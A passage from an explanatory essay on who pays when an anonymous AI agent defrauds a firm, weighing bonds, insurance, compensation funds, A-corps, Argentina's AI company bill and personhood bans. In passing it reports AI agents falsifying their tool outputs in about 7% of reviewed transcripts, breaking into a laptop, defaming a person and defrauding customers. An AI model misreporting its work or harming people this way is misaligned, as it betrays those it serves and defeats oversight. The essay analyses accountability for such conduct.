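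The firm could use such a bond only if K had promised something a computer can check from the agent's actions. "The agent will book a shipment within five days of payment" might qualify, but "the supplies will arrive" doesn't. The payout would have to be $300,000, about half of the stake needed to deter K. The reserve also pays customers in the order they file. If K cheated ten customers and the reserve held $300,000, the first to file would get all of it and the other nine would have to wait for a top-up that might never come.

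Hua and colleagues point out that a dishonest company could also trigger a breach in one of its own sessions and pay the reserve to itself before real victims file claims. They expect this to work only once, because everyone can see the empty reserve and the company's reputation would suffer. But once is enough for a seller who can escape that reputation by returning under a new key. The design also assumes that the company installed the recording software correctly, which is a risky assumption when the launcher is anonymous.

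Escrow is simpler for an ordinary purchase. Xu describes programs that hold a buyer's payment and release it when the seller has met the agreed conditions. The firm would risk only a delay, and K would need no capital. But someone would still have to report to the program whether the boxes arrived.

Bonds and escrow can both pay out even if the agent has no owner, but customers have to insist on them. Arbel and colleagues note that some customers prefer not to look closely at whom they are dealing with, because checking takes time and may drive away business. Customers' demands also do nothing for third parties, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated car.

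### Compulsory insurance

With compulsory insurance, an agent's owner pays a premium and the insurer pays the victim when the owner is liable. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person's expected loss is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the person pays a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm.

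Instead of requiring insurance, the law could require everyone to have a minimum amount of assets. That excludes people who could afford the premium but not the full sum, even if their activity is worth the risk. The better rule depends largely on whether insurers can see how careful their customers are. If they can, they charge careless customers more, and compulsory cover encourages care. If they can't, cover makes people less careful because the insurer pays, and an asset requirement may be better.

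Insurers would find it hard to judge an agent whose owner can change its model overnight. A tamper-evident log like the one Hua and colleagues built would help, since an insurer could require it and raise the premium when the agent started taking risks. But an ownerless agent can't buy a policy, and a hidden principal can ignore a requirement to have insurance, as uninsured drivers do. Liability policies also usually exclude deliberate fraud by the policyholder, which is the most likely explanation of K's behavior.

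### What insurers offered and excluded in 2026

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (a category that includes libel) from a business's general liability policy. A narrower one removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injuries and damage from a business's products and completed work.

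These forms define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Nearly every agent built on a language model would fit this definition. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* quotes a presenter's warning that the language in insurers' filings could exclude any loss in which AI played a part. In 2025, the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and fiduciaries.

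As of July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers would use the ISO forms. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who specializes in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption. She also thought some insurers would see an opportunity and cover AI for an extra premium. In the meantime, older policies that don't mention AI may still cover it.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) cites liability products from Munich Re, a large reinsurer, and its subsidiary HSB. But the law firm Fenwick finds that insurers that explicitly address AI exclude it more often than they cover it.

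These exclusions matter more to strangers than to the firm. If an AI agent steers a shop's delivery robot into a pedestrian, the new exclusion could stop the shop's general liability policy from paying her when it otherwise might have. The firm lost only money on a contract, which such policies generally don't cover. It would do better to buy its own insurance against fraud or a supplier's failure to deliver. It could then claim without finding K's owner, although an insurer might reasonably refuse to cover a $300,000 advance payment to an anonymous seller.

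### A fund for victims of untraceable agents

Compensation funds for road accidents provide a model for paying victims who can't find anyone to sue or can't collect a judgment. Shavell noted in 1986 that car insurers in New Jersey contributed to a public fund that paid victims' uncollected judgments. In Britain, motor insurers fund a body that compensates people injured by untraced drivers. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan describe a similar American fund for pollution, which can pay when the polluter is unknown, missing or judgment-proof.

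A fund for victims of AI agents could collect a levy from model developers, hosting companies, marketplaces and registered agents. It would pay when a victim proved that an agent had caused the harm and that a reasonable search had found no one to pay for it. The levy might be small. If a hundred victims a year each had the same $260,000 shortfall as the firm, the fund would need $26 million a year, or $26 for each of a million agents, plus the cost of running it.

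The main danger for a compensation fund is fraud. Someone could launch an agent, pay it $300,000 from a company she secretly controls, claim that the agent never delivered what the company paid for, and collect from the fund while keeping the $300,000 in another wallet. Funds that compensate victims of hit-and-run drivers face a milder version of the same problem, because people can blame a dent on a nonexistent car. EU law therefore lets these national funds refuse claims for property damage by unidentified vehicles unless the accident also seriously injured someone.

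An agent fund could exclude customers' advance payments for the same reason and mainly compensate people who never chose to deal with an agent. The firm would then get nothing, which seems right, because otherwise the owners of honest agents would be paying for its failure to use escrow.

### Zucca on splitting, shared defects and capital

Any scheme that relies on money behind each agent has to deal with two problems: who bears the cost of harm, and when owners and developers would still take enough care. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyzes both in a November 2026 paper on what would happen if AI systems became legal persons. According to the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats personhood as a financial arrangement that separates an AI entity's assets from its owner's and limits the owner's loss to what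 is in the entity. The argument also bears on K, because an owner whom nobody can find already has limited liability in practice.

The first problem is that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business into many. Suppose the law requires $300,000 of capital for a business like K's, in proportion to its size. The owner divides it into ten entities with $30,000 each. If one of them takes $300,000 from the firm, the firm can collect only $30,000, which is less than K's wallet holds today. Zucca finds that even less extreme splitting, which leaves a few units of activity in each entity, keeps most of the protection. Requiring $300,000 from every entity regardless of size would make splitting expensive, but it would also shut out honest sellers who only trade in small amounts.

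The second problem is that many entities run on the same model. Insurance works because accidents mostly happen to different people at different times. If a thousand agents each had an independent 1% chance of causing a loss this year, an insurer would expect about ten claims. If a single defect had a 1% chance of making all thousand fail together, the average would be the same, but a bad year would bring a thousand claims. Pooling premiums doesn't help much when agents fail together. The best way to reduce the risk is to fix the model, so the developer's incentives matter most. Zucca says that under current law, developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause.

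Zucca compares the arrangement to securitization, in which a lender bundles its loans and sells claims on the repayments to investors. A lender that sells all the risk has little reason to check whether borrowers can repay, so regulators usually make it keep at least 5% of it. In this comparison, the model developer is the lender and the victims are the investors, except that the victims never agreed to take on the risk and can't charge for it.

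Zucca concludes that 5% would be far too little for AI, while acknowledging that the rule has a different purpose. If a defect caused $100 million of harm and the businesses using the model could pay only $20 million, a 5% share of the unpaid $80 million would cost the developer $4 million. Zucca argues that the developer would take enough care only if it had to bear nearly all of the $80 million, or the full $100 million if nobody can observe its safety work.

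His other comparison is with insurance regulation. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% probability. This is a sensible way to keep insurers solvent, but a similar rule would give AI companies little reason to prevent rare disasters. For example, a company with no other large risks might face a 0.4% chance per year that a shared defect causes $1 billion of harm. The company would need no capital for this disaster, because it falls within the 0.5% of outcomes that the rule doesn't cover. Reducing the chance to 0.1% would prevent $3 million of expected harm a year but wouldn't change the capital requirement. If the disaster would bankrupt the company, most of the benefit of reducing the risk would go to other people.

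Zucca proposes three measures: adding up liability across all entities under common control; making developers liable for harm from defects in their models and requiring them to hold capital to pay for it; and judging capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency. The first measure isn't enough on its own. In the ten-entity example, the firm would recover its $300,000 if it could collect from all ten entities. But if a shared defect made each entity cheat a customer out of $300,000 in the same week, the ten victims would have to divide $300,000 between them, and the firm would again recover only $30,000.

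Adding up liability has a more basic weakness in K's case, because someone has to prove that the ten entities have the same owner. Making the developer pay avoids this problem, but the firm that suffered the loss would still have to trace it to a defect in a particular model.

In the abstract posted as Private Law Theory's *Kyle Logue, ‘Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI’*, the legal scholar Kyle Logue approaches developer liability by asking what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He opposes making developers pay when AI financial advice goes wrong, partly because market losses hit everyone at once and nobody can insure them. Zucca, by contrast, thinks simultaneous losses are a reason to make the developer pay. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can fix a faulty model but can't prevent a stock market crash. Logue's case for liability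 concerns physical harm, so it may not cover the firm.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, proposes that the law require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. A developer couldn't meet the requirement by setting up a captive insurer that covered only that developer. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the company didn't fund the research. A mutual could monitor its members' safety work and would have a reason to do so, which may address part of Zucca's worry about work that nobody can observe. But Trout would leave routine losses, which would include a $300,000 fraud, to other arrangements.

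### Repairs, corrections and explanations

Sometimes a victim would rather have the harm undone. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes agreeing on the repair before the agent acts. Its system allows an action only under terms that specify the action's scope, how to recover from it, what counts as evidence, and how much collateral backs it. If an agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, for example, the planned repair might be to return the extra 450, and the bond would pay only for what the repair left uncovered, such as a $900 shipping bill. This should let a small bond cover more harm, although Hua and colleagues note that the tests used synthetic data and deliberately injected failures.

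Many actions have no such repair. Nobody can unsend an email, and the firm can't normally reverse its payment without K's cooperation.

When an agent harms someone's reputation, a correction can matter more than money. The MJ Rathbun agent attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, and a share of the agent's wallet would have helped him little. A platform can often take down or label a false post without knowing who runs the agent, so a victim should usually ask the platform first.

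Victims may also want to know what happened. K's signed contract and the payment record would support a claim against an insurer or a fund, but they don't show why no supplies came. A full log of the agent's actions might show why, and could help the firm decide whether to pursue the launcher, a hacker or the developer.

The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence. Hua and colleagues cite METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which investigated the Hugging Face intrusion and found that agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. A useful log therefore has to come from software that the agent can't change. Even if K's launcher kept such a log, they would have no reason to hand it over if they had no bond to lose.

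## Should such an agent be made a legal person?

If K were a legal person, the firm could sue it by name and would have a valid contract even if K turned out to have no owner. But K's wallet would still hold only $40,000, so the firm wouldn't recover more unless the law also required someone to set money aside. It might recover less, because a hidden owner who was later found could argue that the firm had dealt with K alone.

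### A bundle of rights and duties

Legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can assign separately. A company can own land, sign contracts and sue, but it can't vote or marry. A young child can own a house but usually can't bind herself to sell it. Leibo and colleagues compare this to property, where the law can let a person farm a field without letting her sell it. They would give AI agents only the rights and duties that solve a practical problem, so an agent could, for example, face penalties without having a vote.

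A legal person doesn't have to be conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious, after more than a century of struggle by the local Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor. The river's status mostly gives people duties toward it, whereas K's customers would want K to have duties toward them. K would also need at least the right to own property, so that it could pay its debts.

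Moral status is separate from legal personhood. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake. Roman law didn't treat enslaved people as legal persons, though they could suffer, and a company is a legal person even though it feels nothing. Arbel and colleagues accordingly keep their practical case for AI companies apart from any moral one. Leibo and colleagues separate the two less sharply, since they think communities confer both and no fact about an AI's inner nature settles either. The firm doesn't need to take a side, because it can ask whether personhood would help it recover its money without knowing whether K's agent has feelings.

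### From AI trustees to electronic persons

In his 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Lawrence Solum first asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages money for someone else's benefit. He imagined a human trustee who lets an AI choose the investments, then handle the payments, until she has almost nothing left to do. One objection was that an AI couldn't compensate anyone for mismanaging the money. Solum answered that it might be insured, so even in this modest case someone other than the AI would have to supply the money.

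In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would make good any damage they caused. It also listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that a robot couldn't be a legal person in the way a company is, because a company has humans who represent and direct it. The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

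In *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant accepted that legislators could make an AI a legal person, but objected to the consequences. They argued that people whose rights an electronic person violated would struggle to hold it accountable, and that humans could use it to escape their own liability.

This has happened with other kinds of legal persons. The International Tin Council, which governments had set up by treaty to steady the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. The creditors sued the member states, which were publicly known and most of which could easily have paid. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that only the council owed the debts, because it was separate from its members.

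### Companies with no members

The open letter assumed that a company always has humans behind it. The American law professor Shawn Bayern had already questioned this in 2014, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose members can write most of its rules. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member. She puts some money in, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns. The program still isn't a legal person, but it directs a company that is.

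Many state statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern read one widely copied model statute as letting the operating agreement override that rule. Other scholars have disputed his reading, and a court might well refuse to believe that legislators meant to let an LLC continue without members. Bayern also described a variant in which two companies own each other, so each always has a member on paper.

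Lynn LoPucki took the possibility seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He predicted that companies under a program's control would do best in crime, where having no human to imprison is an advantage. The company would give the program a respectable identity to trade under. LoPucki also doubted that any government could enforce a ban. He argued that registrars often don't know who controls the companies they register, and that a company rejected by one state can quickly move to another that will accept it for the fees.

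If K's launcher had used Bayern's method, the firm would be in a slightly better position. It could deliver court papers to the company's registered address and obtain a judgment for $300,000. It would then collect the $40,000 but have no member to pursue for the rest. It could still sue the founder if she had planned the fraud. But if she had been honest and had resigned years earlier, she would probably owe nothing.

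### A company that AIs run and humans own

Arbel and colleagues propose keeping the company but restoring humans as its owners. Their "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Founders would have to disclose the people who ultimately own the A-corp, and a public record would show any change of owner, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, the three scholars' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

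The government would issue each A-corp a secure digital key. The human owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could then take any lawful action on the company's behalf. The manager could also give other agents narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to $500 on printer ink. A contract or payment would count as the A-corp's act only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The technology is much the same as the signature on K's contract, but a public office would know whose company the key belonged to.

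The certificate is meant to provide thin identity, which links an AI's action to a human. For thick identity, which distinguishes one agent from another, Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp would hold both. An AI manager that gave broad permissions to an agent with different goals might see the company's money disappear, so it would choose its subagents carefully and check on them. A-corps whose agents worked against each other would run out of money. The surviving A-corps would act like single agents with stable goals, and a court could deter them by threatening to take their assets.

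This is a clever way to avoid deciding which copies of a program are the same agent, but it assumes that an agent needs a company to hold money, and K holds $40,000 without being one. If an agent can keep money in an ordinary wallet and buy computing with it, it can leave just enough in its A-corp to look solvent. To prevent this, the companies that sell computing would have to turn away any agent without a certificate. Selection also favors survival over good behavior, so an A-corp whose agents agreed to cheat customers and hide the proceeds could last a long time. Meanwhile, the customers of badly run A-corps would bear the losses.

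Suppose K had been an A-corp's key. The firm would have looked it up before paying and found a company and its owner's name. When the supplies didn't arrive, the firm could have sued the company, collected the $40,000, and questioned the owner under oath about the other $260,000. American courts can undo transfers that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors, so the firm might have recovered some of the missing money from whoever received it. The owner would also have been personally liable if she had ordered the fraud. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have averted the harm, but it could be disputed whether that covers an owner who handed over the key and never checked on it again.

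An A-corp would be less help to the retired teacher whose laptop an agent broke into. An agent selling something shows its certificate because the buyer asks for it, but an agent breaking into a laptop has no reason to show one, and under the proposal an act without the certificate isn't the A-corp's act. Courts would need a further rule that attributed harm to an A-corp when its money or computing was used to cause it.

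### Duties that attach to the agent itself

Leibo and colleagues are more willing to accept an agent without an owner. They think an agent needs to be "addressable", meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear the consequences of what it does. A company becomes addressable by registering, and an agent might do the same or have a cryptographic address.

K nearly qualifies as a legal person already, because anyone can identify it, check its signatures and send messages to its wallet. A legislature could therefore make any agent with a known public key liable for its own debts, much as a ship can be held liable for a collision. Agents wouldn't have to apply, so the rule would cover those that are hiding or have lost their owners. An A-corp, by contrast, exists only if somebody founds it.

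The difficulty is deciding what the person is. If the law treats the key as the person, K's agent can move its money to a new key and leave behind a person with no assets. If the law treats the program as the person, someone has to work out which copies count as the same person. A ship raises neither problem, because there is only one of it and it can't strip itself of assets. An A-corp also avoids the difficulty, because the company remains the same person whichever programs run it.

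Under maritime law, a claim against a ship doesn't normally release the shipowner, who remains personally liable up to any limit the law sets. If legislators gave duties to agents, they could copy that rule and make the owner liable for K's debts along with K. Otherwise, the owner would have a strong reason to argue that K was a legal person, to avoid liability for those debts.

### Argentina's automated companies

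On May 29, 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. Six days later, President Javier Milei promoted it in the *Financial Times* as creating "non-human corporations", which could have human shareholders but would not need them, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Current Argentine law has no concept of a company without persons, according to El Cronista.

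The bill is less radical than the op-ed. In both of its arrangements that matter for AI agents, the legal person is the company, not the AI. Article 14 lets a company do business through AI agents without employees, but the company must declare this in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" (automated) in its name. Articles 258 to 265 create a new type of company, modeled on DAOs, in which members hold tokens and software carries out their decisions. Humans must fill its administrative body, and the public registry must record their identities.

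The company's own assets cover its debts. In an automated company they also cover harm that its AI agents cause, and in a DAO company they cover harm from running its software. A DAO company's administrators are personally liable only for their own misconduct, such as fraud, abuse of their powers or a breach of the law or the charter. The bill also makes the promoter, who signs the founding document, liable for obligations taken on while the company is being formed. That liability ends once the company has properly registered and taken over those obligations, although The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) presents the promoter as a human "on the hook" for the company's debts. After that, if the company owes a customer more than it has, usually no human must make up the difference.

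What owners must disclose is less clear. Milei wrote in his op-ed that companies would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, the people who profit from a company in the end. The CLS Blue Sky Blog summary criticizes the bill for leaving out such disclosure. The requirement seems to depend on the type of company. A DAO company's charter must explain how its software ensures that only members with verified identities can acquire tokens, and a later software change that defeats those checks is a ground for dissolving the company. Article 14, on automated companies, requires only the declaration and the name. Milei may have had in mind the register of beneficial owners that Argentina's law against money laundering separately created in 2024. It is also hard to see whom a company without any human shareholders would disclose.

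The three scholars also fault the bill for lacking registries. This is better understood as a complaint about registries of agents, since the bill does provide for a national digital register of companies. A victim couldn't use that register to find out which company's agent had harmed her. The scholars call the "Automatizada" label "a label, not a leash". An official would have trouble adding restrictions because, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* by the Argentine law firm Marval, public registries may not restrict or add conditions to what the law allows. Marval also explains that a single member could own any type of company and that single-member companies could own other single-member companies. This would make it easy to put several companies between an agent and the person who profits from it.

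Suppose K belonged to a company called K Supplies Automatizada. The firm could sue that company for the $40,000. If K used the DAO form instead, the firm would also know the administrators' names and could sue any who had taken part in the fraud. But if K had never registered, as in the actual case, the bill would not help the firm.

Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister who designed the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think the automated companies it would permit would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). The bill then stalled until the government revived the committee debate on August 11 (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). Specialists gave the senators conflicting advice (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). On August 29, Beraza reported that the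 government had just been defeated on a land law and was negotiating changes to the company bill to win votes (*El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*, 2026). A competing proposal in the lower house would also permit automated companies but adds rules on human responsibility and the identification of real owners (Cámara de Diputados, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*).

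### The liability-shield argument

Opponents of AI personhood mostly worry that people would use personhood to keep the profits from an agent and leave its victims with the losses. In a post that PYMNTS quotes, one Argentine AI specialist called the combination of non-human corporations and unregulated AI "programmed impunity". The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered Milei in the *Financial Times*, warning that legal status would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. He also argued that an AI does not fear prison. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks an agent deserves no more legal standing than a laptop.

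Milei replied in an official statement, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He argues that the riskier AI-run companies are, the more important it is to be able to identify the assets behind them. If an AI cheated him, he says, he would rather have a company's assets to claim against than no protection.

That comparison is fair if the AI has no owner, since the victim might otherwise get nothing, but it is misleading if the AI has one. Under existing law, the person K trades for owes the firm the full $300,000, even if K has no money. If she put K into a limited company, she would normally risk only what the company held. In his op-ed, Milei called limited liability a precondition for AI systems that act unpredictably, so he evidently expects owners to value that protection. He also cited *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, in which a court let claims go forward on the theory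 that a DAO was a partnership, as proof that existing law fails such businesses. But the ruling helped the DAO's customers, because partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts.

Milei also finds a contradiction in Harari's argument. Harari says that punishment can't affect an AI, but also that an AI would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, because bankruptcy would be its death. Milei concludes that AI-run companies would probably be more cautious than human-run ones. This is plausible for a company with plenty of money, but a company close to bankruptcy has an incentive to gamble. Suppose K's company has $40,000, owes the firm $300,000, and can bet everything on a one-in-twenty chance of winning $400,000. An AI that dreaded bankruptcy would take the bet because it is the company's only chance of survival, even though the bet loses half its stake on average. If the company loses,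 the firm bears the loss.

Milei has the stronger argument on one historical point. Harari compared AI-run companies to the Dutch East India Company, which burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and ruled the region as a private empire. Milei answers that the company could do this because a state had given it the power to wage war and sign treaties. Nobody proposes giving K military power, but the liability-shield argument applies equally to an ordinary company that leaves its customers unpaid.

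Limited liability is a familiar risk of dealing with a company, and the firm could have read K's accounts before paying or asked the owner for a personal guarantee. The retired teacher had no chance to do either, so if legislators create companies for agents, there is a good case for making owners or insurers cover strangers' losses in full.

### Laws that bar AI personhood

Some American states have already ruled out legal personhood for AI. Since 2022, Idaho law has denied personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. In 2024, Utah barred all governmental entities, including courts, from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property, marrying, or serving as directors, officers or managers of a company.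 It would also make humans and companies responsible for the harm AI systems cause. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, offered legislators a model bill on the subject.

The Idaho and Utah laws would change little in K's case. K isn't a legal person now, and its owner, if it has one, already owes the money. The laws also don't clearly prevent the arrangements that worried LoPucki. In a company with no members, the legal person is the company, and neither statute takes that status away from companies. An A-corp would probably be allowed for the same reason. Ohio's bill would block an A-corp because it wouldn't allow the AI manager that an A-corp needs.

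Declaring AI systems nonsentient confuses moral status with legal personhood. A company is a legal person without being sentient, so the declaration gives no reason to exempt an agent from having to pay its debts. If a later generation of AI turned out to have feelings, the declaration wouldn't change that.

Such bans are arguably premature. No one has publicly confirmed an ownerless agent, so legislators don't yet know which problems they will have to solve or how common those problems will be. A broad ban could prevent legislators from giving agents duties without rights, which is the least risky version of Leibo and colleagues' idea. It could also make officials reluctant to approve a register of agents if giving registered agents legal duties looked like a step toward personhood. Agents will enter the economy whether or not the law recognizes them, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog piece points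 out, and a ban on personhood doesn't make them easier to identify.

The lack of evidence also counts against creating AI persons now, because that would be harder to reverse than a ban. Abolishing thousands of AI-run companies that own property, employ people and owe money would take years, and their owners would lobby against it. A state that is unsure should therefore probably wait, or pass a narrower law providing that no one can avoid liability for an agent by arguing that the agent is a person. Such a law would leave the other options open.

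### A payer or only a name?

Personhood would give the firm some benefits besides a name. If K is ownerless, the firm would gain a contract it may not have today, and could win a judgment for breach without proving fraud or mistake. If K had cheated several customers, a bankruptcy court could divide the $40,000 fairly among them. K could also hire a lawyer to defend it, even if its owner was afraid to appear.

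Making an agent a legal person doesn't add to the money available to pay claims. In the earlier example, the firm had a 30% chance of finding an owner with $100,000 besides the wallet, so it could expect to recover $70,000 under existing law. If K became a legal person and was liable instead of its owner, the firm could expect only $40,000. If K and its owner were both liable, the firm could still expect $70,000 and might save some legal fees.

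| Version of K | Whom the firm can sue | What it can expect to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law, hidden owner | The owner, if it finds them | $70,000 |
| K liable instead of its owner | K | $40,000 |
| K liable as well as its owner | K, and the owner if it finds them | $70,000 |
| A-corp holding $40,000, honest and careful owner | The company | $40,000 |
| A-corp holding $40,000, owner who ordered the fraud and has $100,000 | The company and the owner | $140,000 |
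| Any version with $300,000 locked up for this contract | Whoever holds the money | $300,000 |

The A-corp helps the firm most when the owner is dishonest, provided that the register shows her real name, because the firm no longer has to search for her. If she is honest and careful, the firm recovers less than it can expect under existing law. The last row shows that the locked-up money matters much more than the legal form, since a bond would pay the firm just as well if K were only a tool. A law that created AI persons could require such capital as a condition, but Zucca warns that owners could split a business into many undercapitalized entities.

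### Would K's agent register?

A voluntary scheme would attract mainly honest sellers, who cause the fewest problems. A person who plans to take customers' money and disappear has no reason to put her name on a public register, and an agent that plans this by itself has no reason to register either. Arbel and colleagues expect customers to create some demand by insisting on dealing with A-corps, but they conclude that voluntary adoption won't be enough and that the law should require it in some fields. In their summary, they suggest starting with high-stakes fields such as finance and healthcare.

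A registration requirement works only if agents are worse off without registering. K sold supplies to a firm that paid $300,000 to an unknown wallet, so at least one customer was willing to skip the check. If banks, marketplaces and hosting companies all refused to serve unregistered agents, K would have had a much harder time finding that customer. An agent running an open-weight model on its own machine could still operate without registering.

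Fraudsters would also register under false pretenses, for example by paying someone with no money to act as the owner or by using a stolen identity, as people already do with ordinary companies. A register's reliability depends on the checks behind it, and governments don't always keep those up. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a federal duty to report their real owners. If K had been one of those companies, the firm could have known its name, address and date of registration without knowing who had the $260,000.

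Registration helps more when an honest owner dies. Her heirs may never learn that she had an ordinary wallet, but shares in an A-corp would pass to them with the rest of her estate, and the public register would show them what they had inherited, so fewer agents would become ownerless by accident. An agent that had already lost its owner couldn't found an A-corp, because there would be no human to sign as the owner. If it were allowed to incorporate alone, the register would have no human owner to reveal.

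## Should every agent need a named human who answers for it?

A rule that every agent must have a named human would have helped the firm only if K's owner had obeyed it, which a cheat has little reason to do. Under a narrower and more promising rule, an agent would need a named person or company before it could do business, and banks, marketplaces and hosting companies would turn away any agent without one. How much victims gained would depend on whether the named party only had to accept court papers or also had to pay.

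### What such a rule has to settle

A principal of record is a person or company registered in advance as answerable for a particular agent. Legislators requiring one would have to decide whether only humans could fill the role. A court can question a human under oath and jail her if she ignores an order. But she will eventually die, she probably can't pay a $300,000 claim, and she may be a junior employee whom the company named to protect its directors. A company can outlive its founders and hold enough capital to pay claims, but anyone can create one for a few hundred dollars and leave it with no assets. It is probably best to allow companies but require them to disclose their human owners, as A-corps would have to.

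The named party's duties matter more. A contact point accepts court papers and passes them on. A payer of last resort covers whatever the victim can't collect from the agent's wallet or from the people at fault. A strictly liable party pays for the harm even if she did nothing wrong, and the victim can claim from her first. If K had only a contact point, that person would owe the firm nothing. A payer of last resort would owe $260,000 once the firm had collected what was in K's wallet and found no one else to collect from. A strictly liable party would owe $300,000 immediately.

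The rule also has to specify what an agent can't do without a principal of record. A ban on operating at all would cover every experiment on every home computer, and police would have no practical way to find the unregistered agents. If the ban is on renting computing, hosting companies can check the register, but this misses agents that run on their owners' machines. If the ban is on transactions, the agent's customers and their banks can check. Transactions seem the best trigger, because a person about to hand over money has a reason to check.

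People die, resign and go bankrupt while their agents keep running. When a principal of record dies, the law could keep her estate liable until someone transfers or cancels the registration, which would give her heirs a reason to search the register. It could let her resign only after she had named a successor or switched the agent off. Insolvency is harder because a bankrupt principal can still be found but can't pay, so only insurance or capital set aside beforehand helps. These rules also assume that the principal can switch the agent off, but if its key is in a sealed processor, she may be liable for an agent she has no way to stop.

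### What being named costs in other registers

In Britain, the registered keeper of a car must tell the police who was driving when a camera records it speeding. A keeper who refuses faces a fine of up to £1,000 and six penalty points. But keepers don't have to pay for an accident just because their name is on the register.

In Germany, a car's keeper pays for the injuries and damage it causes even if she did nothing wrong, up to €5 million for people and €1 million for property in a single accident. Both limits double if the car was driving itself. She usually isn't liable if someone took the car without her knowledge, unless her own carelessness made that possible. The keeper is whoever actually runs the car for her own benefit, so registering it in a cousin's name doesn't remove her liability.

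A ship's named owner may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, because the registered owner of a freighter is often a company that owns nothing else. A 1992 international convention addresses this problem for oil spills by requiring insurance. A tanker's registered owner is liable for a spill regardless of fault, up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil needs an insurance certificate to trade, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. The system works less well against aging tankers that use false flags to evade financial sanctions, some of which carry worthless insurance papers.

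Being named is much less of a burden when the register is only used to find people. An American drone hobbyist pays $5 every three years to register all her drones of 250 grams or more. Each drone broadcasts an identifying number, but only the aviation authority and the police can connect it to her name. Registering doesn't by itself make her liable for a crash.

American states also require every company to keep a "registered agent" (the term is unrelated to AI), a person or firm with a local address that accepts court papers. Commercial registered agents typically charge between $50 and $300 a year and aren't liable for debts the company can't pay. In Delaware, a registered agent can quit by giving 30 days' notice. If the company doesn't appoint a replacement, it loses its charter, and a state official accepts its court papers from then on.

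A contact point for K might therefore cost about $100 a year. A guarantor would cost far more. If one seller in a hundred cheated a customer each year and left $260,000 unpaid, the guarantor would have to charge every seller at least $2,600 a year to cover the loss, plus its own expenses.

### What governments require so far

No law in force appears to require a named party for every AI agent. *AI Identity* (2026) concludes that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. However, California's ban on the defense that an AI acted autonomously and the EU's directive on defective products address some of that liability.

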